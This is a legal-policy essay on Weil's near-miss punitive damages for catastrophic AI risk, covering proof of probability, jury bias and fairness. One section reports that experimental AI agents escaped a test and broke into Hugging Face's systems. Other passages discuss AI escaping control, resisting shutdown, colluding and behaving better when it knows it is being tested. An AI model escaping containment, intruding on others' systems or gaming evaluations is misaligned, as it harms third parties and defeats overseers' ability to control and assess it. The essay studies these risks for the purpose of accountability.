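The published formula uses relative elasticity, *EP* / *EA*, which divides the money among plaintiffs without reducing the total, so it does not do what Weil's reply describes. If every elasticity were 0.01, meaning that precautions against every kind of injury did almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, the ratio would still be 1 and the developer would still owe the full $200 million. To match his reply, Weil would have to reduce the total when all the elasticities are low, and accept that the developer does not pay for the whole danger.

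Weil wrote in his essay that he saw no strong reason to think the cheapest precautions against small harms would fail to reduce large ones. That seems plausible for systems whose failures all come from one underlying fault, but it is hard to be confident of it for systems that can tell when people are watching.

Trout objected that harms correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find, and that punitive damages for them would send developers a "very oblique and noisy signal" about what to fix. He would instead have the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk. Since Weil's formula needs an estimate of *N* anyway, developers could arguably just pay *N* when they deploy a system.

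In the AXRP interview, Weil answered a similar question about taxes by saying that a carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two AI systems of the same size may pose very different risks. He thought regulators could not measure the difference in advance, but a jury would know more once a system had failed in a particular way. This advantage applies only to systems that fail in a small way first.

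### Whether Weil has changed the scheme

Since 2024, Weil has added to the scheme without changing the formula. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he again proposed that developers pay for uninsurable risks in near-miss cases. The host also described bills that Weil had helped draft in Rhode Island and New York. They would make a developer strictly liable when its system did something that would be a tort if a person did it, provided that no user or intermediary had intended or could reasonably have anticipated it. That would help victims get compensation, but as the host described them, the bills did not include punitive damages for unrealised risk.

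Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued that insurance would probably not make companies pay for the risks they create unless they were also liable for the harm. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil's talk on 27 February 2026 had the same three parts as before: strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

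The main addition is catastrophe bonds, which would increase how much developers can pay. Reti and Weil (2026) proposed them in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, and insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and earn high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil estimated that five large AI developers might each pay about $10 million a year. At an interest rate of 10% to 14%, their combined $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil thought the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

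Even $5 billion would cover only a twentieth of the gas release, so the bonds would not change the threshold much. But they would charge developers before any accident happened. Each developer's rate would depend partly on an independent assessment of its safety practices, so a riskier developer would pay more every year, even if its systems had never injured anyone who could sue.

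## Can the chance and size of an avoided catastrophe be proved in court?

Weil's formula starts from *N*, the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. In the control-system case, *N* is $100 million because the example assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a gas release. In a real case, the worker would have to prove that probability. He could probably show a jury what went wrong and what might have followed, but the judge might exclude his estimate of the probability, especially if the defendant had built an AI system rather than controls for a chemical plant.

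### Speculation and the standard of proof

Courts do not award damages for speculative losses. A plaintiff has to show with reasonable certainty that he has suffered a loss or will suffer one, though judges require less certainty about its exact size. A shopkeeper whose shop burned down can estimate his lost profits from last year's accounts, but someone who was only planning to open a shop will find it much harder.

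The rule is about compensation, and the worker is not asking for compensation for the release. But judges have applied much the same idea to potential harm. The court in *Mitchell*, for example, rejected the $6 million figure as too speculative. The worker needs to prove that the chance of a release was 1 in 1,000, not that a release would probably have happened, which he could not prove at those odds.

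In most states the worker also needs "clear and convincing" evidence to get punitive damages at all. This standard is stricter than the ordinary civil one (more likely than not) but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It generally applies to how badly the defendant behaved. California's statute, for example, requires clear and convincing proof of oppression, fraud or malice, but does not apply that standard to the amount of damages. So the worker may need strong proof that the maker was reckless but only ordinary proof of how large the danger was.

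Even the ordinary standard of proof, "more likely than not", works badly when the probability of the catastrophe is itself uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe would have caused $100 billion in harm, and jurors think there is a 60% chance that its probability was 1 in 100,000 and a 40% chance that it was 1 in 100. The expected harm is $1 million if they adopt the figure they think more likely, but about $400 million if they take the weighted average of the two. Weil's theory calls for the average, because nearly all of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the higher figure is right. But jurors who have been told to decide what is more likely than not could easily settle on $1 million.

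### Could a judge admit the estimate?

Before an expert can give the jury an opinion, the judge has to decide whether it is reliable enough to hear. In federal courts, the test is in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and many states have something similar. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence, Rule 702* (2023), the side calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

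- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The current wording of Rule 702 took effect in December 2023. Daniel Capra, reporter to the drafting committee, describes its history in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Many judges had let jurors hear expert opinions based on thin data and decide how much to believe, although the rule already required judges to exclude such opinions. The committee therefore wrote the burden of proof into the rule. It also wanted judges to stop experts from claiming more than their methods could support. Its main concern was forensic witnesses, such as those who match marks on bullets, because many of their methods were subjective and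 had no known error rate.

Judges also use a checklist from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They consider whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether any standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. According to the committee's notes in the U.S. Code, testimony must also be "not speculative", and the more subjective and controversial the inquiry behind an opinion, the more willing judges should be to exclude it.

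An engineer who estimated the chance of a gas release could do fairly well on this test. Valves, sensors and alarms have failure records that others can check even if no disaster has happened. The engineer could combine these records as the nuclear regulator did at Davis-Besse.

An expert who estimated that an AI model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people would have much more trouble getting the estimate admitted. There is no set of similar disasters to compare it with, so nobody can say how often the expert's method is wrong. Another specialist might estimate the same model's risk at 1 in 10, or 1 in a million. A judge could exclude the testimony because there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion, a ground the Supreme Court accepted in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997).

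The rule is less of an obstacle to the plaintiff than this suggests. The committee wrote in 2000 that judges rarely exclude experts, and that an opinion must be reliable but need not be correct. Two experts who use different methods and contradict each other may both testify. An expert can also draw on other experts' reliable opinions, so a careful survey of specialists might count as data.

The notes also allow an expert to explain general principles without applying them to the facts, which may be the safest option in an AI case. One expert could explain how AI systems come to deceive the people supervising them, and another could report how the system at issue behaved in tests. The jury would then understand the danger quite well but would have to guess its probability.

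An estimate from before the accident would be better evidence, since one factor in the notes is whether experts formed their views independently of the lawsuit. Insurers routinely make such estimates, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* includes case studies of how they have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. If an insurer had charged the maker $20 million for a $10 billion policy against a release, it presumably thought the odds were no worse than 1 in 500, or it would have expected to lose money. The maker's own risk assessment would be useful for the same reason, but a company has a reason not to write down its estimates if it expects a jury to read them.

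### Before the accident, after it and now

Experts also have to agree on which probability they are estimating, because the chance of a release depends on what the estimate takes into account.

Suppose 1,000 plants install the control system, and 100 of the systems have a hidden software fault. A faulty system has a 1 in 100 chance of releasing gas and the others have none, so we would expect one release among the 1,000 plants. The fault also leads to an injured worker at 95 of the 100 faulty plants, while ordinary causes injure a worker at 405 of the other 900. Workers are therefore injured at 500 plants, which matches the 1 in 2 chance in the original case, and 95 of those 500 plants (19%) have the fault.

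| What the estimate takes into account | Chance of a release | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker knew before start-up | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |
| The worker's injury as well | 1.9 in 1,000 | $190 million |
| Investigators' discovery of the fault as well | 1 in 100 | $1 billion |
| The fact that the danger is over | 0 | $0 |

All four rows are correct, and a lawyer could honestly defend any of them. The worker's lawyer would prefer the third row, and the maker's lawyer would prefer the last, since the gas never escaped and the plant has now shut the system down.

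Weil uses the first row. In his post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he explains that an accident changes the estimate in two ways. The system is more likely to have been dangerous all along, but less likely to ever cause a disaster, because its owner will probably recall it. The company had neither fact when it decided to go ahead, and damages can only influence a decision through what the company could have known at the time.

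The arithmetic also supports the first row. Weil's formula already doubles the worker's award to make up for the half of cases in which nobody is hurt. If the jury used $190 million in the formula instead of $100 million, the worker would receive $380 million, and the maker would pay $190 million on average for a risk valued at $100 million.

Weil's post says the accident may help evaluators choose which disasters to investigate, but should not change their estimates of how likely those disasters were. He was less strict in the AXRP interview, where he said that "we can update" on how a system failed, as long as we do not overdo it, because the failure can reveal what the company knew or should have known.

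The two statements are easier to reconcile if the accident is evidence about what a proper test would have found. Suppose a $50,000 test before start-up would have exposed the fault. A reasonable maker would have run it, so the maker of a faulty system should have known the chance of a release was 1 in 100. If no test available at the time could have found the fault, the figure stays at 1 in 1,000. The worker's award would be ten times larger in the first situation, so much of the trial would be about whether a test could have found the fault.

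### Adding up the paths

For an AI system, Weil proposes that evaluators start by listing the ways in which it could cause a catastrophe. For each path, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it. Another set would estimate the probability that the system would actually take that path if it could. If *L* is the loss at the end of a path, the expected harm from that path is

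P(could) × P(would, if it could) × *L*,

and adding up the paths gives an estimate of *N*. The figures in this example are invented:

| Path | Could it? | Would it? | Loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down a power grid | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $50 million |
| Helps somebody release a virus | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| Permanently escapes human control | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $10 trillion | $100 million |
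| **Total** | | | | **$250 million** |

Weil describes the total as a lower bound because there may be paths that nobody thought to list. This is right only if the estimates for the listed paths are not too high. The evaluators also have to avoid counting the same disaster twice, which could happen if a system escaped human control and then shut down a power grid.

Expert evidence that a system could cause a catastrophe is easier to defend under Rule 702 than evidence that it would. Evaluators can test whether the system can do a difficult task in a controlled setting, and the other side's experts can repeat the test. Showing what the system would do is harder because the relevant behaviour may be very rare. If a system behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 trials. Showing with the same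 confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without misbehaviour. The trials also have to resemble real use, and the system must not behave better because it can tell that it is being tested.

Weil would also have evaluators consider other signs of danger, including whether a system seeks power, resists being shut down, colludes with other AI systems or can modify itself. Most people would agree that a model with these traits is more dangerous, but there is no accepted way to convert those traits into a dollar amount.

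### Two zeros

Because the probability is multiplied by *L*, even a small error in it can change the damages enormously. Lowering the estimated chance of a gas release from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 cuts the expected harm from $100 million to $1 million, and the worker's punitive damages under Weil's formula from $200 million to $2 million. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages falls from 100:1, which a court would probably strike down, to 1:1, which hardly any court would question. The $20 million safeguard, clearly worth buying at the higher probability, would cost far more than the expected harm at the lower one.

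No one could soon tell from experience which of the two figures is right. About 3,000 plants would have to run the system without a release before a statistician could rule out a chance of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

Weil accepts that there may be no single correct value. He would let jurors choose any estimate within the range that a reasonable person should have reached. For a chemical plant, this range might be fairly narrow. If the range ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, *N* could be anything from $1 billion down to $1 million.

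Gabriel Weil said in his AXRP interview that he was not very worried about inaccurate juries. A company decides how careful to be before it knows which jury it will get, so it responds to the award it expects. Overestimates by some juries and underestimates by others should cancel out, as long as juries are not biased overall.

That works if juries are as likely to be $50 million too high as $50 million too low. It does not work if they are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, which seems more realistic when nobody knows how many zeros to write. Half of the juries would then put the expected harm at $1 billion and half at $10 million. The average is $505 million, about five times the right answer, even though neither kind of error is more common. (Juries may also be biased by knowing that something went wrong, which psychologists have studied in experiments on hindsight.)

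Estimates of the risk from AI also differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but hardly changed their forecasts. They made these forecasts before the release of most of the AI systems debated today.

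Weil pointed out that the jury would be estimating the risk from one system, not the chance that AI in general will cause human extinction. He hopes that the way the system failed will help the jury estimate that risk. It may, but specialists whose estimates of the risk from all AI over a century differ eightfold could easily disagree more about one model over one summer. Weil expects each side to hire its own expert, and Rule 702 would often let the jury hear both.

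### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Weil had already been writing about warning shots for two years.

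Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff because the agents entered its systems without permission. Its documented loss looks modest. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* relays the company's account that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that it found no effect on other models, datasets or packages that customers use. Hugging Face must also have spent money investigating and repairing the damage, but press accounts of the resulting lawsuits give no figure. Hugging Face filed neither of the two lawsuits those accounts describe.

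The earlier suit came from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, as ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported at the end of September. The agents had not touched the group's computers. The group claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, which carried ABC's story. That expense is a bit like the cost of a medical test, which somebody incurs because of a danger. The group wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI said the suit was "completely without merit".

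On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court, San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites the BBC as saying this appeared to be the first suit by a US state over the incident. Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

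The nuisance claim is partly about harm that has not happened. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's view that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. But Bonta does not appear to have estimated how likely this harm is. He says in his complaint that the risk of future harm is unknown, and blames OpenAI's lack of transparency.

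If Hugging Face sued for punitive damages, the potential harm it could most easily prove would be harm to itself. Its engineers could testify about which other systems and customer data the agents could have reached, and an accountant could estimate the cost of losing them. *Williams* allows a court to count potential harm to the plaintiff.

The risk of an attack on a power grid would be much harder to prove, even leaving aside that most of the victims would be outside the lawsuit. On Weil's "could it" question, the break-in shows that the agents could get into one technology company, but an expert would have to explain why a grid operator would be no harder to break into. On "would it", the evidence partly helps OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for material related to the test they were taking, and an agent trying to pass a test has no obvious reason to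 cut off the power. The plaintiff could answer that nobody at OpenAI had expected the agents to attack Hugging Face either.

OpenAI probably has the best evidence, because it holds the models and the records of its tests. A private plaintiff can demand documents once a lawsuit has begun. Bonta's office has already served a subpoena, but says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, have also published reports on the July attack. METR is one of the two groups Weil suggested in 2024 for estimating catastrophic risks.

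Under Weil's approach, a jury judging the July test could consider only what OpenAI knew or should have known before it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed signs of earlier escapes from its test environments and had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The jury could consider both allegations. The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, which could not have affected what OpenAI knew in July. That escape matters more for later tests, because each escape a company learns about raises the risk it should expect from the next test.

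The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, of which it had publicly reported 27. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations, but the number is the nearest thing to a track record. If there were exactly 80 incidents, all similar and independent, and none was a catastrophe, they would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe in such an incident is below about 4%. It could be 1 in 30 or 1 in a billion.

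California may not need a better estimate, because none of the remedies it seeks depends on one. It wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, though a court could count violations in other ways. The claim for profits could be worth far more. Accountants would have to work out what OpenAI gained by testing as it did, but not how likely its agents were to attack a power grid. As of 17 November 2026, no court had ruled on any of California's claims.

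## Would juries follow instructions based on expected harm?

Even if the judge lets the jury hear that the chance of a gas release was 1 in 1,000, the jurors still have to turn that figure into a sum of money. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Weil how good juries are at applying formulas that a judge gives them. Weil replied that most damages calculations are "pretty black box" already.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the size of a punitive award would depend more on how angry the jurors were than on the probability of harm. But the main experiments are more than twenty years old and all concern accidents that happened, so we have to infer what juries would do about one that didn't.

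### Odds that made no difference

For *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (1999), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman gave 699 people in Phoenix three short cases about reckless companies. In one, a child swallowed pills from a bottle falsely labelled childproof. In every case the victim had already won $200,000 in compensation, and the company made about $150 million a year. The researchers varied only how often companies compensate victims in such situations: 1 time in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5.

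If the jurors had divided the harm by the chance of paying, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend, their awards would have varied enormously. They hardly varied at all:

| Chance that the company pays | Punitive damages under the formula | Average award by mock jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $894,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $973,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,000 |

The researchers averaged the logarithms of the awards so that a few enormous awards would not dominate the result. The differences were small, not statistically significant, and in the wrong direction.

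The instructions mentioned deterrence but did not explain why the odds mattered to it, so the jurors may have missed the connection. The researchers therefore put a related question to 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach the economic theory. In their example, a judge struck out $300,000 in punitive damages against an extremely reckless employer because the injured worker had been certain to sue and be paid. About 84% of the students disagreed with the judge. They presumably understood the theory but thought the employer still deserved to be punished.

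Polinsky and Shavell drafted an instruction that tells jurors to estimate a defendant's chance of escaping liability and look up the right multiplier in a table. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages: How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency*, tested model instructions designed to produce efficient awards and concluded that mock jurors were "unwilling or unable" to follow them. The difference matters because a worksheet might help jurors who are unable to follow the instructions, but not those who are unwilling because they think them unjust.

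There is some evidence that jurors would be unable to follow instructions based on expected harm. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes an experiment in which mock jurors had copies of the judge's instructions while they deliberated. When they were tested afterwards on the main points, the median score was 5%. Those were ordinary instructions on punitive damages, and under Weil's formula jurors would also have to compare two elasticities.

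### Agreement about blame but not about dollars

Sunstein and colleagues also asked 899 people in Travis County, Texas, to judge ten cases of injuries from products. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another used the same scale to rate how severely to punish the company, and a third chose a sum in dollars. The researchers then simulated juries by drawing random sets of 12 answers and treating the middle answer as the verdict.

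Punishment ratings from two sets of simulated juries for the same cases had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For dollar awards the correlation was only 0.42. In one case against a large company, the median award was $2 million, but most of the simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million.

The researchers attribute this to the dollar scale, which has no top and no reference point. Two equally angry jurors may disagree about whether a severe punishment is $100,000 or $10 million. They suggested that juries could give ratings, which a court would convert into dollars using a survey of what the public would award. In their data, this roughly halved the error in a typical case. But it only improves the measurement of the public's anger, and a juror's rating of 5 out of 6 doesn't show the court whether the chance of a release was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

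Four of the Texas cases came in two versions, one with a milder injury, and the compensation was $200,000 in both. The milder injury did not make the company's behaviour seem less outrageous, but it lowered the average punitive award from about $1.17 million to $728,000. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) calls this effect "pronounced".

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. Woody (1999), a psychology dissertation, found that mock jurors could not ignore the plaintiff's injury when they decided on punitive damages. Courts allow juries to consider the harm, so this is not necessarily a mistake under current law. It would be a mistake if jurors were instructed to base punitive damages on expected harm, and it would probably make the award for a near miss too small, because they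 would see one injured man and a town where everybody is well.

### The same railway before and after an accident

Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people who know that something happened tend to think it was likely all along. Hastie and Viscusi (1998), in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, tested this on 277 citizens. In their scenario, regulators had ordered a railway to stop running freight trains until it improved a section of track. One group decided, before any accident, whether the order should stand. The other group learned that the railway had lawfully kept running and that an accident had damaged a river and the property beside it, then decided whether the company should pay punitive damages.

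In the first group 33% decided against the railway, and in the second 67% did. The average estimate of the chance of a serious accident was 34% in the first group and 59% in the second, although the researchers had told people to estimate the chance as it stood beforehand.

The gap in verdicts may arise partly because the two groups answered different questions. The gap in estimates may also be partly reasonable, since an accident is evidence that the track was dangerous. A juror who thought the chance of an accident was equally likely to be 10% or 58% would start with an average of 34%, and could reasonably move to 51% after the accident. But Weil needs jurors to estimate *N*, the expected harm from catastrophe, from what the company knew or should have known when it went ahead, and the gap in estimates appeared even though these people had instructions to do much the same thing.

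A judge's warning about hindsight may not help. Hastie and Viscusi describe an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that had no operator for a drawbridge in winter. Of the students asked to decide beforehand, 24% would have hired one. Of those told that a barge had hit the bridge and caused damage along the river, 57% thought the city should have hired one. Warning some of the students that hindsight is always 20/20, and that they should imagine how things might have gone differently, made no appreciable difference.

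The railway study also varied the damage. Some people learned that the accident had cost $240,000 and others $24 million. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, report that the amount had no effect on any of their measures. Hastie and Viscusi treat this as a failure. Improving the track would have cost $2.3 million, far too much to spend on avoiding a $240,000 accident, yet 66% of the jurors who heard the lower figure found the railway liable for punitive damages.

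A kinder interpretation is that jurors may have seen the $240,000 accident as a lucky version of a much worse one, since the railway could not have known in advance how large the accident would be. A jury should think this way if it is going to charge for unrealised risk. The experiment does not show whether the jurors were doing so or just ignoring the numbers.

### Would hindsight raise or lower the price of the gas release?

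The worker's jury would know that he was injured and that the gas stayed in the tank. Hindsight could distort its view of both facts, and both distortions would reduce the award under Weil's formula.

Suppose hindsight raised the jurors' estimate of the chance of injury from 50% to 87%, the same proportional increase as in the railway study. Because the formula divides by the expected compensable harm, the worker's punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $115 million. The Phoenix researchers likewise pointed out that hindsight could make Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier too small.

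In the case of the release, jurors know that nothing escaped, and hindsight should make that outcome seem more inevitable than it was. Even a slight shift would matter. A juror who goes from 99.9% to 99.99% confident that the gas would stay in the tank cuts *N* from $100 million to $10 million.

Other errors push the estimate up. The worker's lawyer might spend days explaining how the gas could have escaped, and Hastie and Viscusi, reviewing earlier research, say that people usually overestimate small risks that have been drawn to their attention. They add that people overreact to new technologies and to risks whose size is uncertain, which would matter even more in a case about an AI system.

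It is hard to say which of these errors would be larger, and the answer may differ between juries. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that jurors made particularly large errors about negligence when the probability was low and the loss was large. Every case under Weil's scheme would involve a low probability of a large loss.

### The company that did the arithmetic

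In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu severely burned its passengers. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's analysis of the risk of fires and the cost of design changes. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 citizens accident cases, in some of which the company had done such an analysis.

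According to one abstract of the article, even a company's sound analysis of costs against lives did not make punitive damages less likely. According to another, such analyses made punitive damages more frequent. Companies also paid larger penalties if they had used a higher value of life, as government agencies do. Viscusi thought jurors used the company's figure as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it.

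Suppose the maker of the control system had estimated the chance of a release correctly, valued each life at $10 million, and rejected a safeguard because it would cost $150 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm. On Weil's theory this was the right decision, and the maker should pay the charge for the danger and continue without the safeguard. Jurors would see a memo in which a company put a dollar value on the lives of a town's residents and decided not to protect them. They would probably award more than if the maker had valued each life at $1 million, and perhaps more than if it had never considered what a release would do.

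MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, was not surprised by Viscusi's result, given the anger at Ford for rejecting an $11 safety change to its Pinto car on the basis of a similar calculation. The jurors' reaction also has some basis in law, because a company that knows about a serious danger and goes ahead is closer to recklessness than one that never noticed it. But Weil wants to charge developers for the risk whether or not they were to blame, and jurors who see the damages as punishment will struggle to do that.

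### Would a judge do better?

Hastie and Viscusi also gave the railway case to 95 state judges. Of those who decided it as if before the accident, 15% ruled against the railway, compared with 25% of those who decided it after. The difference could be due to chance in a sample of that size. All the judges who ruled against the railway after the accident had made estimates that put the expected harm at more than about 3.6 times the cost of the repairs.

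The judges' average estimate of the probability rose from 20% before the accident to 36% after it, about the same proportional increase as the jurors'. The judges' experience seems to have kept hindsight from affecting most of their verdicts but not their estimates, and Weil's formula requires an estimate.

These judges had also signed up for a course in law and economics and knew they would discuss the survey there, so they may have been unusually comfortable comparing costs and benefits. Sunstein and colleagues noted that a judge choosing a punitive sum uses the same scale as a jury, with no upper limit, and would need guidelines to be consistent.

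### Who paid for the research

Exxon funded the Texas study and the Phoenix study of 699 people, and helped fund Hastie and Viscusi's work. At the time it was fighting the $5 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez*, so it stood to gain from evidence that juries set punitive damages badly. The researchers disclosed the funding and said that the conclusions were their own. Exxon's funding is a reason to want the experiments repeated by researchers with other sponsors, though it does not make the results wrong.

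Richard Lempert, a professor of law and sociology, attacked the railway study in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, calling it a failed attempt to use social science to argue for legal change. Viscusi and Hastie (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, replied that his account of their research was "confusing and incorrect". They also stated that deterrence is the only coherent and practical reason to have punitive damages. The Phoenix jurors' disregard for the odds is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Weil's formula, but it will not trouble a reader who thinks that punitive damages should express a community's outrage.

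The simplest criticism is that these were not trials, since people in Texas and Phoenix read a few paragraphs and wrote down a number without discussing it. Discussion might have corrected some of their mistakes, but it also seems to inflate awards. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens and found that a jury's award was systematically higher than the median amount its members had wanted beforehand. They thought that people arguing for a higher sum had a built-in advantage in the debate.

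### When the errors do not cancel

Weil's reply, that inaccurate awards still deter if the errors cancel out, has some support from Sunstein and colleagues. They accept that unpredictable awards can still be efficient if companies can work out what to expect, but they think the unpredictability will make risk-averse managers too cautious.

But the biases in these experiments would cancel out only by coincidence. Deliberation raises awards, outcome bias probably lowers them for near misses, and hindsight can distort two parts of the formula at once.

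Even if juries' errors cancel out on average, judicial review can make the average award too low. Judges often reduce punitive awards but seldom increase them, and federal judges may not increase a jury's award at all. Suppose half of all juries would give the worker $20 million and the other half $380 million, for an average of $200 million, the amount Weil wants. If courts cut every award above $200 million to that amount, the average falls to $110 million.

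Weil also said that the jury's number has to track the risk, at least roughly, and the experiments weaken his reply most on this point. If every jury awarded $200 million to an injured worker, however dangerous the system was to the town, the awards would be exactly right for this maker and would not vary. But installing the $20 million safeguard would not reduce its punitive damages. It would save only the $10 million that the maker expects to pay after a release, so the maker would leave the safeguard out.

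Rival experts probably give Weil's proposal its best chance of working. Nobody suggested a sum to the jurors in Phoenix, whereas here the worker's expert would suggest $200 million and the maker's might suggest $2 million. Sunstein and colleagues cite evidence that jurors move towards the figure a plaintiff demands, especially when they are unsure of their own. If a safeguard lowered the figures that both experts could honestly defend, it would probably lower the award too, even if no juror understood the formula.

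## Is it fair to punish for a catastrophe that did not happen?

Suppose a jury follows Weil's formula correctly and awards the worker $200 million in punitive damages. The maker of the control system could still call the award unfair. It might argue that a rival took the same risk and paid nothing, that its own conduct was not blameworthy, that other juries could make it pay again for the same danger, or that one man should not collect for a risk to a whole town.

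### Two makers and one accident

Two hypothetical companies sell identical control systems to plants in similar towns. At one plant the worker is standing beside the machine when it fails, and at the other he is at lunch. The first company owes $2 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, while the second owes nothing.

Philosophers call this kind of problem moral luck. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, used the term for cases in which we judge people for things that depend partly on factors beyond their control. One of his examples is a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for the child's death. He would have been just as negligent if no child had appeared, but he would have felt bad only about not having the brakes checked.

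Nagel did not think the problem had an easy solution. It seems right to blame people only for what they control. But luck also shapes our characters and the choices we face, so applying that principle consistently would mean giving up nearly all moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes a more modest answer from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who argued that two people can be equally blameworthy even if one is to blame for more things. On that view, the first company is to blame for an injury as well as a danger, but it is no more blameworthy than the second.

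Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, asked whether tort law could be fair when so much money depends on luck. In his example, two drivers called Fate and Fortune each glance away from the road at an advertisement for a shoe sale. Fortune drives on without incident. Fate hits a motorcyclist, Mr Hurt, who will need a wheelchair for the rest of his life and sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate. According to *Luck in Tort Law Day 2* (2011), a philosophy blog's notes on the chapter, Waldron thought the government should pay for accidents like this.

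Goldberg and Zipursky (2007) defended the existing law in *Tort Law and Moral Luck*. They argued that tort law lets people who have been wronged seek redress from whoever wronged them, so it matters whether the carelessness hurt anyone. Hurt has a claim against Fate, who injured him, but Fortune injured nobody and so faces no claim. In *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, Zipursky (2008) distinguished between how much fault a person's conduct shows and which events count as that person's actions. Fate and Fortune are alike in the first respect but differ in the second, because injuring a man counts among Fate's actions and not Fortune's.

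This is a good defence of the $2 million but a much weaker one of the $200 million, because neither company gassed its town. Near-miss damages make the unlucky company pay mostly for a catastrophe that neither company caused, whereas the unlucky person in the usual examples of moral luck at least pays for what he caused.

### Drawing straws

A better defence may come from an argument about attempted murder. Lewis (1989), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, imagined two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. They are equally malicious and dangerous, but Dee hits and Dum misses. Dee is sentenced to death and Dum to a short prison term. Lewis rejected the usual justifications for this difference. For example, a successful attempt may suggest that the attacker tried harder, but Lewis thought this evidence far too unreliable to justify the gap.

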